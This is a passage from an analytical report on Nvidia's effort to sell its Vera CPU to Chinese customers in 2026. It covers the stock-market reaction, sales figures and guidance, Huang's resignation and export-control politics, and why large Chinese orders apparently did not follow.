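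The CPU shortage weakens the test further, because selling a Vera to a customer still waiting for Intel chips would not have taken away a sale Intel could have made that summer. Investors could even have read the report as good news for all CPU makers, since it suggested that Chinese companies needed more processors than they could get.

The two rivals' gains are therefore weak evidence of how much Vera threatened them. They do show that investors were buying shares of CPU makers that week but did not count Nvidia among them.

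### Earlier news about China

Nvidia's stock had reacted clearly to some earlier China news. The table uses the Nasdaq Composite as the market benchmark and a beta of 1.5. For the H200, the table combines two trading days because reports of the approval circulated before Trump announced it on the evening of 8 December.

| News | Trading days | Nvidia | Nasdaq | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
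| H20 licence requirement and charge | 16 April 2025 | −6.9% | −3.1% | −2.3% |
| US promise to license the H20 again | 15 July 2025 | +4.0% | +0.2% | +3.7% |
| H200 approval | 8 and 9 December 2025 | +1.4% | 0.0% | +1.4% |
| Vera sales pitch | 12 June 2026 | +0.2% | +0.3% | −0.3% |

The April 2025 figure probably understates the reaction. The new licence requirement also affected AMD and lowered other chip stocks, so the Nasdaq fell partly because of the same news. The July figure is more reliable because the market hardly moved that day. The December figure is the least certain, since 1.4% over two days is well within Nvidia's normal range.

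The stock's reaction in July 2025 gives a second way to estimate what Vera might have been worth. Nvidia's market value was about $4 trillion, so an abnormal return of 3.7% was worth roughly $150 billion. If H20 sales would have been about $32 billion a year, investors added a little under $5 of market value for each dollar of annual sales that might return.

At the same rate, $1.1 billion of Vera sales a year would have been worth about $5 billion, or 0.1% of Nvidia's value in June 2026. That is a quarter of the estimate based on the price-to-earnings ratio. The difference makes sense if investors in 2025 already doubted that sales in China would last.

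They still proved too hopeful, and the stock responded less to the H200 approval. By June 2026 the two US permissions had brought in almost no revenue, so investors had little reason to bid up the stock over a sales pitch without a signed order.

### The weak run before 12 June

Nvidia's stock had been falling for a month. It reached its high for the year, $235.74, on 14 May, according to Convex's *Nvidia (NVDA) in 2026* (2026). By the evening before the Reuters report, it had lost 13%. The stock was up about 10% for the year, while a fund that tracks US chip stocks had gained 95%, as Malik noted. On Stocktwits, the mood among small investors in Nvidia had worsened from "bearish" to "extremely bearish".

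Concern about China was part of the reason Nvidia's shares fell steeply on 5 June, though not the largest part. StockStory's *Why Nvidia (NVDA) Shares Are Getting Obliterated Today* (2026) gave two reasons for the fall. A strong jobs report had made interest rate cuts less likely, and Senator Elizabeth Warren had invited Huang to testify about Nvidia's business in China and its compliance with export rules. Investors could therefore see news about China as a sign of political risk as well as lost sales.

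Nvidia also missed most of the recovery. CommBank's *Wall St indexes jump as strikes against Iran cancelled* (2026) reports that chip stocks rose 7.9% on 11 June, their biggest one-day gain since April 2025. Nvidia rose 2.2%. Compared with other chipmakers rather than the whole market, it did badly both on the day before the Vera news and on the day itself, when Intel and AMD rose strongly.

According to Malik's headline, the stock was heading for a fourth losing week. Instead, Nvidia rose nine cents, from $205.10 at the close on 5 June to $205.19 on 12 June. It would have ended the week lower without Friday's gain of 32 cents, but the S&P 500 rose 0.5% that day, so the broader market could easily explain that gain without the Vera news.

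### Whether small orders keep customers

Some commentators thought investors should have cared more. The broker XTB wrote in *Nvidia Finds a Back Door Into China* (2026) that the sales pitch could be among the year's most important developments for investors in AI. It accepted that the first orders would be small, but argued that keeping large customers is often worth more than a short-term rise in sales. It added that the more of its systems a company builds from Nvidia products, the harder it is for that company to leave.

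This argument has some merit. A supplier that stops selling to a customer loses its contacts among the customer's engineers and its place in their plans. If Washington and Beijing both allowed GPU sales again, Nvidia could restart faster with companies that already ran its servers. Vera was also the first new data-centre product in years that Nvidia could offer in China without weakening it to meet US limits.

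But Chinese customers were still buying Nvidia's other products, and the largest also used its GPUs abroad. Tom's Hardware reported that the first Vera deployments would be restricted to these customers' overseas sites. They would therefore mostly strengthen ties Nvidia already had and do less for its position inside China.

Vera also does little to keep customers with Nvidia. Nvidia's GPUs do this well because so much AI software relies on CUDA, the company's own programming platform, whereas most programs for Vera also run on other Arm chips. The advantage XTB described is much stronger when a customer buys Vera together with Nvidia's GPUs and networking, a combination Nvidia could not sell in China.

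By then the main obstacle to GPU sales was the Chinese government, not a lack of goodwill among customers, and selling a few hundred Vera servers would do little to change the government's position.

Even if the argument is right, the effect could be too small to see in the share price. Suppose that Vera orders raised the chance of a lasting return to GPU sales in China by one percentage point, and that this return was worth $150 billion, roughly the value investors added in July 2025. The orders would then have been worth $1.5 billion to Nvidia on top of the profit on the CPUs. That is over a hundred times the price of the 600 chips in the planned test order, but only about 6 cents a share.

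## Did Vera sales in China follow?

Vera sales in China apparently did not reach a scale that mattered to Nvidia. No Chinese order or delivery was publicly known by early December 2026, and Nvidia assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China in its forecast for the quarter to January. Customers elsewhere wanted more Veras than Nvidia could supply. Chinese companies may still have bought a few hundred for tests without anyone reporting it.

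### Chinese orders after June

The evidence of Chinese demand is still Reuters' June report that some clients were interested and one large cloud company planned to order 300 servers for tests. News searches in English and Chinese for Vera together with Alibaba, ByteDance or Tencent find no report of a later order, test or delivery, though August, the earliest delivery date Nvidia had given Chinese clients, has passed.

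Small purchases could easily have gone unnoticed. The planned test order was worth about $12 million, far too little for Nvidia to mention in its results. The buyers also had reason to keep quiet because, as 快科技 noted, regulators look more closely at advanced American chips in Chinese data centres.

A Chinese company could also rent Vera CPUs from Oracle, which was offering them in its cloud by November. Nvidia would then record only a sale to an American company.

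### Shipments and buyers worldwide

Reports differ on when Vera shipments began. Nvidia described hand deliveries in May on its blog. In July the company said customers including OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX had received the chip in June, according to 新浪网's *英伟达发布Vera CPU新细节，芯片已交付OpenAI等企业* (2026). On 2 September, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Nvidia begins shipping Vera CPU for AI data centres* that deliveries had just begun, but gave no volumes and named no customers. He also placed Vera in Nvidia's GB300 systems, which use Vera's predecessor, Grace, so his article is weak evidence for a later start. Most likely a few customers had complete systems by June and larger volumes followed in late summer or autumn.

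Nvidia named more customers as the year went on.

| Date in 2026 | Customer | What Nvidia announced |
|---|---|---|
| May | Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Oracle | Delivery of the first complete systems |
| 24 August | SpaceXAI | Will use Vera to run AI agents |
| 26 August | Amazon's cloud business, AWS | Will deploy Vera, partly as a standalone CPU |
| 17 November | Oracle | Vera is generally available in its cloud |
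| 17 November | CoreWeave, Meta, Nebius, Nscale, OpenAI, Verda | Are building with Vera |

The SpaceXAI announcement comes from dpa-AFX's *NVIDIA Vera CPUs To Power SpaceXAI Agentic Workloads* (2026). The AWS deal was mainly for GPUs. Nvidia said in its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that AWS would deploy another 2 million GPUs by the second quarter of fiscal 2029, along with an unstated number of Veras. The press release that TechPowerUp reproduced lists the November customers and includes Meta's plan to expand its use of the CPU. Nvidia was also looking for buyers outside AI companies, and in November it announced a version of the Vera rack for scientific computing.

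None of the customers in the table is Chinese. Nvidia named Alibaba in March and ByteDance in March and May, before anyone could buy the chip in quantity, but its November list of Vera users includes neither company.

The omission doesn't prove much, because the list is incomplete. It also leaves out Anthropic, which received one of the first systems. By November Nvidia also had a political reason not to advertise Chinese customers. Still, a large deployment at ByteDance would have been a strong endorsement of a new processor, and Nvidia had been willing to mention the company in May.

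### Whether Vera was on course for $20 billion

It is unclear whether Nvidia kept its target of nearly $20 billion in standalone CPU revenue for fiscal 2027. On the November call, Kress said demand for CPUs far exceeded supply and forecast that total CPU revenue would more than double in fiscal 2028, compared with 75% growth for the whole company, according to 东方财富网's abridged Chinese translation, *英伟达财报电话会* (2026). Doubling would bring revenue to $40 billion if Vera reaches $20 billion in fiscal 2027, but only $24 billion if it reaches $12 billion.

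A second figure of nearly $20 billion also came up on the call: the revenue from whole Vera Rubin systems, including GPUs, in their first quarter of volume shipments. It is easy to confuse with the CPU target.

That figure allows a rough check on the target. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from $89.0 billion in the second quarter to $107.6 billion in the third. Vera Rubin accounted for nearly $20 billion of the third-quarter total, and sales of older Hopper GPUs to China for another $2.4 billion. All other data-centre products, including standalone Vera, therefore brought in just over $85 billion, almost $4 billion less than the quarter before.

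To reach the $20 billion target, Nvidia had to make most of its Vera sales in the second half of the fiscal year, or close to $10 billion a quarter on average. If Vera sales had reached that level in the third quarter, sales of Nvidia's other products would have had to fall by more than $10 billion in three months. That is possible, since customers were moving from the older Blackwell GPUs to Rubin, but Kress described Blackwell sales as still strong. Vera sales were probably well below $10 billion in the third quarter, and Nvidia would have needed very large fourth-quarter sales to reach the target.

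This calculation assumes that Nvidia does not count standalone Vera CPUs in its Vera Rubin revenue. Huang treated the two separately in May. If Nvidia now combines them, Vera sales could have been higher than the calculation suggests.

### What the November guidance assumed

Nvidia forecast revenue of $130.0 billion, plus or minus 3%, for the quarter to 31 January 2027, with no data-centre compute revenue from China. The forecast is 12% above third-quarter revenue of $115.8 billion, but the fourth quarter is a week longer, so revenue per week would rise only about 4%, from $8.9 billion to $9.3 billion. Without the third quarter's Hopper sales to China, which Nvidia did not expect to repeat, the weekly increase would be about 6%.

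Nvidia does not seem to have published a definition of "compute" that mentions CPUs, but its accounts leave little doubt that the category includes them. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%* shows that Nvidia divided its data-centre revenue of $51.21 billion for the quarter to October 2025 into just two parts, compute ($43.03 billion) and networking ($8.19 billion). A server CPU is not a networking product, so its revenue must belong to compute.

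Nvidia therefore assumed no Vera sales in China for the rest of fiscal 2027. That assumption probably also covers sales to Chinese companies' own data centres abroad, since Nvidia reports revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters. If the guidance instead uses the place of delivery, the $130 billion could include Veras for a ByteDance site in Malaysia.

Nvidia's habit of leaving China out of its guidance is better understood as caution about revenue that either government could stop than as a forecast of zero sales. In August it excluded China from its third-quarter guidance in the same words, then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper GPUs there. Nvidia beat the $108.0 billion midpoint of its forecast by $7.8 billion, and the Hopper sales made up nearly a third of the difference.

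Leaving Vera sales in China out of Nvidia's forecast also makes almost no difference. A 3% margin on $130 billion is $3.9 billion in either direction, more than three times even $1.1 billion of such sales. A test order would be too small to show up in the total.

Kress said outright that Hopper shipments to China had stopped, AsiaOne reported, but published accounts of the call include no such statement about Vera. The guidance is good evidence that Nvidia had no large, firm Vera orders from China for delivery by January, because Nvidia could have included those in it. But the guidance does not rule out test orders, or larger orders that still depended on approval from Beijing.

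### Huang's resignation and the new committee

Huang resigned as chief executive and left the board on 12 November, after disclosures of personal conduct that did not meet Nvidia's standards. AsiaOne reported that he faced allegations of affairs with two employees and an alleged Chinese spy. Harvey Jones, the board's chair, said five days later that it did not intend to reinstate him.

Huang's resignation cannot explain weak Vera sales between August and October, because that quarter had already ended, but it could well affect later quarters. He had lobbied for months for permission to sell the H200, and he was the executive who had said China was part of Nvidia's CPU market. His successor will have less personal standing to argue in Washington for Chinese sales, and the nature of the allegations makes the subject harder to raise.

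On the day of the November results, Nvidia also announced a permanent board committee on national security and export controls. Its members will include independent directors, outside advisers and lawyers. The company's trade compliance and national security teams will report directly to it, according to Tao and Chi's *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (2026). Jones said national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported.

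Zhang Xiaorong, who heads a research institute in Beijing, told Tao and Chi of the Global Times that the committee might lead Nvidia to restrict itself. The Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in presenting US controls as harmful to American companies, but Zhang's point is fair for Vera in particular. US law probably lets Nvidia sell the CPU to most private Chinese companies, so an internal committee may be the strictest American check on such a sale. It could consider whether a big order from ByteDance would look bad in Congress, even if the order needed no licence.

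Nvidia may have stopped shipping Hopper chips because it had changed its China strategy, but Beijing's import restrictions could explain the halt just as well. Now財經台's *【對華策略有變？】英偉達停止向中國出貨Hopper晶片 冇交代原因* (2026) cited Bloomberg analysis that called the halt a clear shift, since Nvidia had always tried to expand in China. AsiaOne reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because China had not approved large-scale imports. Spread over that many chips, $2.4 billion would be only $4,000 each, a small fraction of an H200's price. Nvidia therefore cannot have counted most of the stock as third-quarter sales to China, and it had little reason to send more.

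### Scarce supply or reluctant buyers

The shortage of Veras is a plausible reason for weak sales in China. Nvidia could sell every CPU it made to customers whose governments would not interfere. On the November call, Nvidia said it allocated scarce products mainly by whether a customer's data centre and funding were ready. Large Chinese companies have the money, but they could not be sure of permission to install the chips in China. Such a rule would put them behind Meta or AWS even if Nvidia was willing to sell to them.

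But a shortage cannot explain why not even a test has been confirmed. The 300 servers in the June report would have needed 600 chips, about 0.06% of the roughly one million Nvidia had to sell to reach $20 billion. A supplier that wanted to enter a new market would find that many. Either the servers were delivered without public confirmation, or the customer dropped or postponed the plan.

Chinese orders for another Nvidia product provide a further test of the shortage explanation. Chinese companies wanted the RTX PRO 5500, a workstation graphics card, mainly to run already-trained AI models. In October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had together ordered more than 3 million, worth over $35 billion. Chinese orders totaled more than 6 million, while Nvidia expected to make at most 3 million for the whole world in 2027, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达从字节、阿里和腾讯获得价值350亿美元芯片订单* (2026).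 Stan (2026) wrote in *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* that Nvidia might fill only 5% to 10% of the three companies' orders.

These numbers overstate how many cards the companies needed, because buyers who expect to receive only a tenth of what they order have reason to order too much. But they do show that when Chinese companies badly want a scarce product, they order early and in huge quantities, and the news gets out. If a shortage were the main reason Vera wasn't selling in China, there would probably be reports of large unfilled orders for it too. Journalists pay more attention to GPUs than to CPUs, but an order for even a hundred Vera racks, at about $10 million each including memory, would have been a major story.

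The RTX PRO 5500 orders are also evidence that fear of Beijing does not fully explain the lack of Vera orders. The three companies placed them while the Chinese government was still considering whether ByteDance could buy the card. A company risks little by ordering if it can cancel later, so political uncertainty alone should not have stopped them from reserving Veras. It better explains a lack of deliveries than a lack of orders.

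The most likely reason for the lack of large orders is that Chinese companies wanted Vera much less than they wanted GPUs. They had few good substitutes for an Nvidia GPU, but for a CPU they could wait for Intel or AMD, or buy from Hygon, without moving their x86 software to Arm. Those willing to use Arm could buy from Huawei. The shortage also gave Nvidia little reason to win them over with discounts or early deliveries.

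Timing could partly explain the lack of news about Vera sales in China. If Chinese companies were still testing Vera in December, weak sales in fiscal 2027 would be a poor guide to how many of the CPUs they eventually buy.
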